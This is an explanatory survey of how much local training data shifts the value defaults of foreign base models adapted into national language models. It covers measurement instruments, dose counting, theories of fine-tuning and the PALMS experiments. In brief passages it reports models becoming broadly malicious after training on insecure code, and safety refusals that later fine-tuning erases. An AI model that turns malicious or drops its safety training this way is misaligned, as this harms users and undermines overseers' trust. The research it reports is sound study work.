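# How much local data it takes to shift the values of a foreign base model

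## Base models, value defaults and how a dose is counted

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Along with grammar and facts, it acquires tendencies to approve of some things, condemn others and avoid taking a side on others still. Very few organisations can pay for that first round of training, so most countries that want their own model take an open one from abroad and train it further on local material. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) describes this as the usual case behind announcements of "national" and "sovereign" models. Câmara founded a Brazilian company that develops language models, so he has a stake in the claim, but several national projects' own reports support it. Sometimes a foreign firm does the work itself. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Humain, a company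 backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, had launched an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

A foreign base model trained further on local text usually handles the local language better than the original base model did. That improvement doesn't show whether its values have also shifted, or how much local text it takes to shift them.

### The Polish case and the stages of training

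Poland has documented its project unusually well. In 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs funded a consortium of six research institutions to build PLLuM, a family of Polish models first released in early 2025. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which they trained a model without starting from a foreign one. It wrote good Polish but invented a lot of facts, and the team attributed this to having too little text. They had about 140 billion tokens after cleaning, while the leading models train on trillions. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of a word in English.) So they used base models from Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

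*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) likewise gives the cost of repeating that pretraining as the reason for building a family of Hebrew models on foreign bases. In Slovenia, the team behind GaMS3 also started from a foreign base, and continued the training of Google's Gemma 3 on around 140 billion tokens. They wrote in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) that they believe this step is essential to adapt the model to Slovene culture.

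Local data can enter at four stages, and the Polish team used all of them:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount in PLLuM |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Plain text, with the next token as the target | About 140 billion tokens, or about 30 billion if only openly licensed text counts |
| Midtraining (the Polish team's "annealing") | A small selection of high-quality text and question-answer material | About 500 million tokens |
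| Instruction tuning (SFT) | Prompts paired with model answers | 57,940 examples, about 28 million tokens |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers to one prompt, one of them marked as better | 57,374 pairs |

Not every Polish model went through every stage. The abstract of the same paper gives 77,000 instructions and 100,000 preference items, so the dose depends a little on which version of a dataset one counts.

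The training stages also overlap more than their names suggest. The Polish midtraining set included instruction examples with the chat formatting removed. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on AI Singapore's newest models for Southeast Asia, describes a continued pretraining mix that gives the heaviest weights to instruction data in five regional languages. Reasoning problems, code and translations make up much of the rest. Anyone who compares "continued pretraining" with "instruction tuning" by label alone may therefore be comparing two doses of fairly similar material.

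Foreign influence on a model's leanings can also come after the local data. After continued pretraining on regional text, the Singapore team trained its models to imitate a larger model from the American company NVIDIA, then merged them with NVIDIA's own finished versions.

### What a value default is

A value default is the position a model takes on a question of values or norms when the prompt names no country, culture or persona. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) elicits it by instructing models to answer "using your default judgment without adopting a culture or persona". The default matters because most people don't mention their nationality when they ask a question.

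A model's fluency in a language is separate from its values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly test regional models on language tasks. It cites an Arabic model that linked prayer with drinking alcohol, presumably in correct Arabic.

Knowledge of local customs is closer to values and easier to mistake for them. A model may know that eating with the left hand gives offence in India and still have an American's views on religion or the family. In the Singapore report, the larger model's "cultural" score for Indonesian rises from 48.82 to 67.85. That is a real gain, but the test measures the model's grasp of cultural entities and how they relate, which doesn't bear directly on its value default. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that models often recognised a custom they did not produce. It compared how well their answers matched documented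 behaviour in five English-speaking countries and in 70 others. When the prompt gave no evidence about the culture, the English-speaking countries had an advantage of 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points in free writing, depending on the model. When the models only had to choose among options, the gap ran from −1.4 to 11.2 points. Even with the country named, a model's free answer matched the local behaviour in only 65 to 81 per cent of the cases it got right as a choice.

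A model's default values are also distinct from the answers it gives when told to respond as someone else. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sets out four ways of asking the same survey question: plainly, with the user's country stated, with an instruction to answer as a person from that country, and with a request to predict what such a person would answer. Only the plain version measures a default, and even then the language of the question may act as a cue. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied language and country label separately. Naming the country had a large effect in all three models tested. With the country already named, switching to the local language pushed Claude's answers further towards collectivist values, while Gemini seemed to associate the local language with more personal autonomy. A study that tests a model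 in one language before training and another afterwards will therefore measure the effect of the language change as well as that of the training data.

A model's default is also distinct from its personas. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from those it gave as American personas (0) to those it gave as Saudi personas (1). With no persona, JEV scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, very near the American end but distinguishable from both sets of personas.

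### How researchers measure it

The most common instrument is the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which uses ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll that has run since 1981. Five place people between "survival" and "self-expression" values: how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether they would sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether they rank economic and physical security above self-expression. The other five place them between "traditional" and "secular-rational" values: the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, whether abortion is justifiable, and whether children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence.

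To draw the map, a researcher averages each country's answers, puts the ten questions on a common scale, and finds the two directions along which countries differ most (the first two principal components, PC1 and PC2). *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) uses the standard rescaling, x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, over 88 countries. The researcher then applies the same calculation to a model's answers and measures alignment by the model's distance from a country on the map.

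The trouble is how much the point moves for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions to twelve models in 30 wordings, and repeated one wording with ten random seeds. They then divided the noise by the signal:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

In 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question (42 per cent), the ratio exceeded 1. Changing only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between actual countries. Two models refused some of the questions, so they could not be placed on the map. One was AceGPT, which was made for Arabic speakers and is the sort of model one would want to place.

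This is damaging for anyone who wants to read off a single model's coordinates, but somewhat less so for comparing one model before and after training. The denominator is the spread between models, so a question on which all models agree scores badly even if each model's answers are steady. Using the same wordings before and after training also removes some of the noise, though not all of it, since fine-tuning can change how a model reacts to wording.

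A different instrument compares whole distributions of answers with national polls. Agarwal and colleagues use 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ, and score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution Q, let M be the average of the two. The distance is then

√( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

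where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. With logarithms to base 2 the similarity runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

One of their questions is whether military rule would be a good way to govern. In rounded figures, 63 per cent of Americans answer "very bad", 19 per cent "somewhat bad", 13 per cent "somewhat good" and 4 per cent "very good". Among Indians the shares are 17, 11, 23 and 30 per cent, and 19 per cent refuse to answer. A model that always answers "very bad" has, by this formula, a similarity of about 0.54 to the United States and 0.19 to India. The direction seems right, but 0.54 is low for a model that always gives the typical American answer, because the score also falls when a model's answers never vary.

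A model that picks among the five options at random again scores about 0.54 with the United States, but it scores 0.86 with India, because Indian opinion on this question is widely spread. Fine-tuning that only made a model's answers erratic would therefore look like a large move towards Indian values on this question. Anyone using the measure on lightly fine-tuned models ought to check for this.

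Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, raises a further objection to any score that takes questions one at a time, which is that it ignores how answers correlate. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger public role is also more likely to want mothers of small children to stay at home. He compared the pattern of these correlations in models and in national samples. One Mistral model, allowed to reason before answering and sampled many times, came about as close to average American opinion as Western countries come to one another. But its correlations were 1.62 away from the American pattern, while no two of the human populations he compared were more than 0.95 apart. When the same model was made to give its single most probable answer each time, it was further from American averages than Iran is.

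Other researchers let the model answer freely instead of giving it a questionnaire, which is much closer to ordinary use. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collect five free answers to each of 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives the model's stance distribution, and the size of the drift is the difference between the distributions at two training checkpoints. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 92 per cent.

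But a stance distribution can show that a model has become more favourable to immigration, and without a poll to compare it with, nobody can tell whether the model has moved towards Polish opinion or away from it. The judge is also an American model, and what it classes as a neutral answer on abortion may not seem neutral to a Polish reader. And a base model tends to continue a question where a chat model would answer it, so Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" to get usable answers. The "before" measurement in any such comparison therefore depends partly on that added word.

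Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found that survey-style questions also often draw a neutral answer or a refusal, which hides which way the model leans. A small Qwen model answered 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale 40 per cent of the time. A Llama model refused 10 per cent of the time when told to be a person from a given country, and 30 per cent of the time when given a detailed profile of one. The researchers therefore rewrote the ten survey topics as dilemmas. The question about religion, for example, became whether to support or oppose a company replacing religious holidays with elective ones. They measured the probabilities the model gave to options A and B rather than having it write an answer. All three models they tested appeared more secular and more self-expressive with the dilemmas than under direct questioning.

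Forced choices are also an imperfect measure of values. A model may pick an option because it complies with employment law, for example. When the researchers gave the survey questions and matching dilemmas to 65 Vietnamese respondents, answers to the two agreed to a statistically significant degree on only six of the ten topics. Still, if a model's survey answers remain in the middle of the scale after training on a few thousand local examples, its preferences may not have changed, or they may have changed in ways the survey doesn't detect.

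### Counting the dose

A dose is the amount of local data, which researchers measure in examples, tokens, share of the training mix, or number of repetitions. Papers on instruction tuning tend to count examples, and papers on continued pretraining count tokens, so comparing their doses requires converting between units.

If a country commissions 5,000 examples of 300 tokens each, the instruction set contains 1.5 million tokens. The model might already have had 15 trillion tokens of original pretraining and 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. These sizes are illustrative but plausible. *OpenSeal* (2026) puts the continued pretraining of an earlier Singaporean generation, SEA-LION v4, at about 100 billion tokens on one foreign base and about 500 billion on another. In this example, the continued pretraining is about 67,000 times the size of the instruction set, and the original pretraining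 is 10 million times its size.

There are several reasons to think a token's effect depends on where it appears in training, so token counts alone can't rule out that instruction tuning on this scale matters.

A token holds different amounts of text in different languages, so a dose of billions of tokens can contain a fairly modest amount of text. Kocoń and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 (the component that cuts text into tokens) needs 1.50 tokens for an English word and 4.27 for a Polish one, so a 300-token example holds about 200 words of English or 70 words of Polish. Câmara ran the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through seven tokenizers, and in a widely used commercial one from 2024 the Amharic version still took 6.8 times as many tokens as the English. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that the tokenizer inherited from NVIDIA produces about five times as many tokens for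 Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the team's earlier one.

Training also uses tokens differently at different stages. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict every token. In instruction tuning, developers commonly score only the answer, as the Polish team did, so prompt tokens count towards the total even though the model isn't trained to predict them. The answers already have the form of a reply to a user, whereas an opinion learned from a newspaper column has to transfer from running text to replies.

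The number of updates to the model's weights matters as well. Kocoń and colleagues fine-tuned the same model twice on the same examples and tokens, once with each example on its own and once with up to ten packed into a single sequence. Packing reduces the number of updates. At the team's batch size of 256, one pass over 57,940 examples takes about 226 updates unpacked and could take as few as 23 packed. Average scores were similar, but the packed version did worse at open-ended writing.

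Repeating a dataset increases the dose, counted in training tokens, but adds no new text. Three passes over the 28-million-token Polish instruction set amount to 84 million tokens of training. The team saw serious overfitting by the fourth and fifth passes and settled on two or three, so repetition can only partly make up for a small dataset.

When counting a dose, people most often leave out local data's share of the training mix. Developers add text like the original pretraining data, a practice called replay, so that the model forgets less. According to *OpenSeal*, SEA-LION v3.5 had 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, of which 50 billion were English and 40 billion were code. That leaves 110 billion for ten regional languages, or 11 billion each on average. The total doesn't show how much of this text touches on family, religion or authority. A few thousand examples written about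 such topics could well contain a higher concentration of value-laden text than a national web corpus.

### Selecting a persona or rewriting values

Suppose the default does move. There are two ways to understand what happened, and both serve here as working hypotheses.

Pretraining data comes from many kinds of people, and a model learns to imitate a great many of them, including, to some extent, people from the country that later adapts it. Persona selection is a change in which of these characters the model plays by default, with the others left intact. The American character is still there, and a suitable prompt will bring it back. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly selects how a model presents itself, points this way. Value rewriting is the stronger claim that the values themselves have changed. A shift counts as rewriting if it meets four criteria:

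- It needs no cue, such as a country's name or a persona in the prompt.
- It holds across languages, so that a Polish shift also appears when the question is in English.
- It shows in behaviour as well as in survey answers.
- It survives further neutral training, meaning training on material with no bearing on values, such as arithmetic.

The absence of a cue rules out shifts that exist only as role-play, but it cannot separate the hypotheses by itself, because a newly selected persona is also a default. The other three tests provide stronger evidence, but they are not conclusive either. A persona selected firmly enough, in every language and every kind of task, might pass them all, and the choice between the two names would then make little practical difference.

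These criteria are a choice. An interpretability researcher could reasonably require a change in the model's internal representations and treat behaviour as secondary. A ministry that wants sensible answers for its citizens in their own language might be content with the first criterion alone. Foreign defaults don't fully meet these criteria either. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Claude's answers shifted with the language of the prompt, before anyone had tried to make the model local. A national model that fails the language test may therefore hold its values no less deeply than the model it came from, so the fair comparison is with how the original base model behaves on the same test.

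## What theory predicts about small and large doses

Three accounts of fine-tuning bear on how much local data it takes to change a model's values. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning changes how the model presents what it already knows. Under the persona selection model, it selects a character for the model to play, and under the theory of elasticity, it is a weak influence opposed by a very large body of pretraining data. These accounts mostly concern chat assistants and safety training, so the predictions about national values below are extrapolations.

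### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, after turning a base model into a strong assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 examples, Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment (the training that makes a model helpful and safe) teaches it which format to use with users. The hypothesis doesn't make clear whether values count as knowledge or format. If a view on abortion counts as knowledge, a thousand local examples can only bring out views the model already had, but if it counts as part of the format of an answer, they might be enough to replace it.

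Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to remove the vagueness by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They describe a task by its possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a function that scores the answers. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is then

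C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones and counted their bits, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Each program contained a prompt, a compressed set of fine-tuning examples, or the weights of a small add-on called an adapter. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2 per cent on grade-school mathematics. Before adaptation, none of the three models tested had scored above 29.6 per cent. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller Olmo model's score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap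 with human translations. The best scores on instruction following required programs of a little over a megabyte.

The last few points can require a far larger program than the first few. SmolLM3, a small model, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training (everything they do to a model after pretraining), lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made very little difference. But the developers had included training data for the mathematics and instruction tests, which could explain part of that.

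None of these tasks concerns values, but we can estimate what the measure would give for one that does. Suppose the task is 94 poll questions with five options each, scored by closeness to Indian opinion. Storing four shares per question at five bits each takes 1,880 bits, so a program could hold the whole answer key in about a quarter of a kilobyte, plus some code to look the answers up. It would score very well but wouldn't help with new questions. An instruction to answer as an Indian would be shorter still, and it would also work on new questions if the model had learned enough about India. A low complexity for values would therefore mostly show how little information it takes to call up a persona, and wouldn't show that anyone had changed the model's values.

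A national instruction set contains far more information than this. Assuming the 1.5 million tokens in the earlier example compress to 3 bits each, they contain 4.5 million bits, about a thousand times as many as the Olmo mathematics program. So the hypothesis gives no reason to think that a few thousand examples are too few to shift a default, provided the model has already learned the views those examples express.

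Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, studied something somewhat closer to values. They froze two Llama 2 base models except for the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token. They then trained an adjustment to that layer to imitate Meta's chat versions. The adjusted models matched the chat versions on safety, with the rate of harmful answers falling to zero from 66 per cent in the smaller base model and 80 per cent in the larger one. On average, they recovered only 58 per cent of the chat versions' gain in mathematics and 78 per cent in truthfulness.

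Of the behaviors in these tests, refusing harmful requests is the closest to a value, and it was entirely superficial in this sense. Opinions may well be superficial too, because the first few words of an answer often determine which side it takes, and Chen and colleagues found that alignment changed the model's predictions most in about the first ten tokens.

In the same experiment, the smaller model gave harmful answers 84 per cent of the time when it was given LIMA's examples instead, compared with 66 per cent for the base model. Those examples taught the form of a good answer without teaching the norms that go with it. A small dose of a few thousand Polish examples about tax forms and spelling could easily have the same effect.

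Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to defining "superficial" by the last layer, since training only that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to call a change deep just because it happens elsewhere in the network. This seems right, and it means the missing 42 per cent in mathematics isn't good evidence of deep learning, though the safety result holds either way.

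The dose also depends on the base model. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how far they could compress an adapter before it lost more than a tenth of what training had gained. For the same mathematics data, the adapter needed 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on a related model already specialised in mathematics. Of three datasets, financial tagging needed the fewest bits on six of the seven models.

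David and colleagues measured whatever gain each model made, not what it took to reach a fixed score, so the specialised model's higher figure doesn't mean that the mathematics was harder for it. They looked for a statistic that would predict this figure from the data and the model before training, but found none that carried over reliably from one model to the next. Although the study didn't test values, a ministry would be unwise to copy the dose that worked for another country on a different base model.

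### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters a model learned in pretraining. This character, which they call the Assistant, is the one users talk to.

*The persona selection model* (copy on GreaterWrong) gives the formal version. Pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Each training example then raises the probability of the characters who would have given the example's answer and lowers the probability of the rest.

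One can turn this into a rough calculation of dose. Suppose there are only two candidates, a foreign Assistant and a local one, and that the examples are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds of the local character after n examples = log odds before training + n × e

where e is the average evidence per example, that is, the natural logarithm of how much likelier the local character was to give that answer. Suppose the local character starts at odds of one to a million, a log odds of −13.8, and e is 0.1. The two characters then draw level after about 140 examples. At odds of one to a trillion it takes about 280.

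These numbers are invented, and real doses would be larger because real examples repeat one another. The overall pattern is still informative. Making the local character a million times rarer only doubles the dose, and its probability rises fairly suddenly, from 10 to 90 per cent within about 44 examples.

The amount of evidence each example provides for a character matters much more than how rare that character is. An answer that an American and a Polish assistant would both give, such as the boiling point of water, provides no evidence for one over the other, and neither do a thousand such answers. No number of examples can select a character that the model never learned.

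The more likely problem is that the model has a local persona, but a shallow one. A model pretrained on little text by Poles and more text about them may have a Polish persona made largely of stereotypes, and a small dose of local data would then select the stereotype. On this account, a few thousand examples should work well only if the model already learned a rich local persona in pretraining.

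If training on local examples changes the persona a model adopts, the effects should reach well beyond the subject of those examples. *The persona selection model* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, including that the United States had 38 states. Similarly, local examples about school meals or funerals could shift a model's answers on religion, because people who give local answers on one subject are more likely to give them on the other.

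The wording of the prompts should matter too. Marks and colleagues discuss models that became malicious in other ways after researchers trained them to write insecure code. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because the request explained the behaviour, which was then no longer evidence about the Assistant's character. The same may happen with national instruction sets. If a prompt begins "In Poland, how do people ...", any competent assistant would give a Polish answer, so the answer is little evidence of the Assistant's character. Examples that don't name the country should shift the default more.

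In this account, continued pretraining on billions of words by local writers should make the local characters more numerous and more lifelike, but it doesn't by itself teach the model that the Assistant is one of them. Plain text can teach this if it describes the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training included no examples of such replies. Newspapers and parliamentary records contain few statements about how an assistant behaves.

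Continued pretraining should therefore change the default less than the amount of text suggests, but make a later small dose of instruction tuning more effective. If the instruction data are translated from an American set, they may select the American character again, however much national text the model was trained on before.

There is decent evidence that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. But Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new abilities, and they consider the strictest version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning only reweights existing hypotheses, somewhat too strong for the evidence. One study they cite found that small models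 trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch, so it is hard to rule out that models can learn values the same way.

The account is also hard to refute, because any apparent change in values can be redescribed as the selection of a character that the model had already learned, however weakly. Researchers could test it by measuring how well the base model plays the local persona on request before it is trained on local data, then checking whether this predicts the effect of a small dose.

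### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory, based on compression, that explicitly includes the size of the dose. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so training a model to predict text well is the same as training it to compress text well. When a model of limited size has to compress several datasets together, it saves the most bits by fitting the largest one closely.

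Their mathematical model pictures each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences. The language model can store only the upper layers of the tree, and it merges the datasets in proportion to their size:

p(mix) = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

For a national model, D₁ would be the foreign pretraining data, D₂ the local data, and D₃ a small amount of other training data, called the perturbation. The ratio |D₁| ÷ |D₂| is k, and |D₃| ÷ |D₂| is l. According to the theorem, when k is very large and l is very small, adding D₃ has about k times as large an effect on how well the model compresses the local data as on how well it compresses the pretraining data.

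If original pretraining used 15 trillion tokens, as assumed before, k is 10 million for 1.5 million tokens of local instruction data and 150 for 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. For the Polish doses, k is about 540,000 for the instruction set, 30,000 for midtraining and 107 for continued pretraining.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and stretch represents the change in the model's distance from that dataset, measured by KL divergence. If a disturbance stretches the pretraining spring by a millimetre, it stretches the spring for 1.5 million local tokens by ten kilometres and the spring for 100 billion tokens by 15 centimetres. The analogy is meant to show that later training wipes out a small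 local dose almost at once and a large one much more slowly.

#### The sign of the effect

There is a problem with the direction of the change. Definition 3.1 of the paper sets

normalised compression rate = log M − compression rate

where M is the number of leaves in the stored part of the tree. The compression rate is compressed length divided by original length, so lower is better, and a higher normalised rate must be better too. Yet the paper's next lines describe a smaller normalised rate as the better one. The theorem then has the normalised rates of both datasets rising as D₃ grows. By the formula, unrelated data would improve the model's fit to everything else. By the gloss, it would worsen the fit to both datasets, which is evidently what Ji and colleagues mean.

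Neither reading can be right for a very small D₃. Before D₃ is added, the mix is already the best joint code for D₁ and D₂. A very small change from that optimum leaves their total code length unchanged to first order, so shortening one dataset's code must lengthen the other's by the same amount. The proof in the paper's appendix is wrong here because it drops the local data's term from a denominator when calculating the effect on the pretraining data. The dropped part is as large as what remains, and restoring it reverses the sign.

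Suppose 90 per cent of the pretraining data and 10 per cent of the local data favour answer A, with k = 10. The mix then favours A 82.7 per cent of the time. Adding a little evenly split data (l = 0.1) lowers that figure to 82.4 per cent. The code for the pretraining data gets longer by about 0.002 bits per answer, and the code for the local data gets shorter by about 0.021 bits. The second change is roughly ten times the first, as the theorem requires, but the extra training has moved the model towards the local data. Extra data that resembled the pretraining data would have moved the model the other way.

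A see-saw with its pivot near the heavy end is thus a better picture than two springs. The ratio k still holds after the correction, but the theory no longer supports the claim that any small disturbance pulls a model back towards its pretraining. That claim has to rest on experiments, in which Ji and colleagues did see fine-tuned models revert quickly.

#### The assumptions behind it

The theorem's most serious problem for national models is that it ignores the order of training. It treats all data as if the model compressed it at once, whereas developers add local data last. Suppose again that the pretraining data favour A 90 per cent of the time and the local data 10 per cent. In a joint mix, 1.5 million local tokens would lower the model's 90 per cent by 0.000008 percentage points, and 100 billion tokens would lower it by about half a point. This can't describe a model fresh from fine-tuning,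 since LIMA's 1,000 examples changed how a base model answers almost everything. The theorem may still help predict where a model drifts under more training, but it can't predict how far a dose initially moves the model.

Counting all the pretraining data is also questionable, because Polish text probably matters more than the rest for a question in Polish. If Polish made up 0.1 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens (another assumption), 100 billion new tokens would outnumber the original 15 billion Polish tokens almost seven to one. Within Polish, k would be 0.15, and the theorem, which requires a very large k, would no longer apply. In English, k would still be very large. On this reading, the compression argument predicts that continued pretraining shifts a model's values much more in the local language than in English, which is one of the patterns used to test for value rewriting.

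The theorem also applies only when l is very small. The Polish project used 28 million tokens of instruction data after about 140 billion tokens of continued pretraining, so l is about 0.0002 and the condition holds. It fails when a country gives a foreign model 1.5 million tokens of local instruction data and then a similar amount of preference optimisation, because l is then close to 1. The theorem therefore does not predict what happens when developers continue training the cheapest kind of national model.

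Ji and colleagues name a different assumption as their main theoretical limitation. They assume that the probabilities in each dataset's tree follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. They also assume that the datasets are independent, although local and foreign text surely have much in common. The factor of k doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it follows from the optimality of the joint code, whatever the distributions are. They only help determine which dataset gains and which loses.

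#### Accounts in which order counts

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow the model step by step instead. They split the effect of each training step into a push from the new data and a pull from the model's current state. In their simplest case, with s as the probability that the model gives an answer of the desired kind (here, the local position), the pull is proportional to

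−s × N(local) + (1 − s) × N(foreign)

N measures narrowness as the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens the model uses to express a position. It equals 1 if the wording never varies and 0.1 if ten wordings are equally likely. Suppose the model takes the local position 90 per cent of the time and has ten wordings for the foreign one. The pull back is −0.89 if the local position has only one wording, but about a tenth as strong, at −0.08, if it has ten.

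This formula does not include the size of the pretraining corpus. A few thousand local examples in varied language could keep their effect through later training better than a larger templated set. In experiments with safety data on two base models, templated sets lost their effect faster, even when the later training used ordinary instruction data.

Huang and colleagues also trained models towards a behaviour and then reversed the training until the models' scores were back near the starting point. Models that had trained longer in the first stage still relearned the behaviour faster. A joint mix with more data ought to be harder to shift. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that the relative pattern of influence between training examples stays roughly the same throughout training. That may be reasonable for 5,000 examples, but there is little reason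 to expect it over 100 billion tokens.

The content of the later data also seems to matter. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on different sets of 3,000 harmless examples. The examples with the largest gradients, which call for the biggest weight changes, moved the models closest to their pretrained state. After training on these examples, a Qwen model had a KL divergence of 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its aligned version. After training on examples with mid-sized gradients, the divergences were 0.18 and 0.17. Many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, unlike the long answers the model usually gave.

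This gives elasticity limited support at the level of single examples. The gradients' size correlated only modestly (0.18 to 0.41) with their alignment with the direction back to the pretrained weights, and only in parts of the last layer. For a national model, the result suggests that two later training sets of equal size could erase quite different amounts of a local shift.

### The predictions compared

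The accounts differ most over continued pretraining. Under elasticity, it is the only dose with much chance of lasting, while under the persona account it may do little to the model's default character until instruction tuning selects a local one. None of the accounts predicts how much data it takes to rewrite a model's values rather than select among those it already has. The row on elasticity follows Ji and colleagues' intended reading, with the reservations above.

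| Account | A few thousand local examples | Billions of tokens of local text | A threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial alignment hypothesis | Enough to move the default, if the base model has already learned the views and the examples express them | Needed only for views and knowledge that the base model lacks | None; returns diminish, and the last gains can cost thousands of times more than the first |
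| Persona selection model | A wide and fairly sudden shift if pretraining holds a rich local persona; a stereotype, or very little, if it doesn't | A richer local persona, but a changed default only if something marks the Assistant as local | A tipping point at which the local persona overtakes the foreign one, set by the evidence in the examples more than by their number |
| Elasticity | A shift that later training quickly undoes (k ≈ 10 million) | A much more durable shift (k ≈ 150), probably stronger in the local language than in English | None while k is large; the theorem no longer applies once local data rival the pretraining data in size |

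## Fine-tuning experiments with tens to tens of thousands of examples

A few dozen examples can visibly change the views a model expresses. OpenAI researchers found this in 2021 with GPT-3, then the company's main language model, and later experiments with from 69 conversations to about 256,000 have mostly had similar results. These experiments are weaker evidence about national values, because in most of those aimed at a particular country, researchers also told the model during the test which country to answer for.

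### Eighty examples

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down a position on each, such as treating beauty as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with those positions. Only ten of the questions covered topics the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

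OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts the size of its dataset at about 120 KB, or perhaps 20,000 words. GPT-3's pretraining text was 570 GB, almost five million times as large. Every model except the smallest made two passes over the examples in batches of four, for a total of 40 weight updates.

The researchers did this with eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and asked each one 40 new questions. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The average score rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on political opinion, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Larger models improved more.

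The effect spread well beyond the training questions, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among them. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was extrapolating from pretraining text that already expressed the desired positions, an explanation close to the later persona selection model. They therefore warn that the method may have difficulty with cultures poorly represented in the pretraining data.

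That warning is important for national models. The positions in PALMS came from American law and human rights norms, and all the questions were in English. GPT-3's training data surely included many writers who held such views, so 80 examples were enough to get the model to express them.

The control also has a weakness. Solaiman and Dennison tuned a second set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, which lowered the toxicity of the models' answers, but by less than the 80 examples did. The test consisted of questions, and the passages weren't answers to questions, so some of the advantage of the 80 examples may come from teaching the model to give a calm and complete answer, whatever its values. The researchers suggest a stricter comparison, with a dataset expressing the opposite values.

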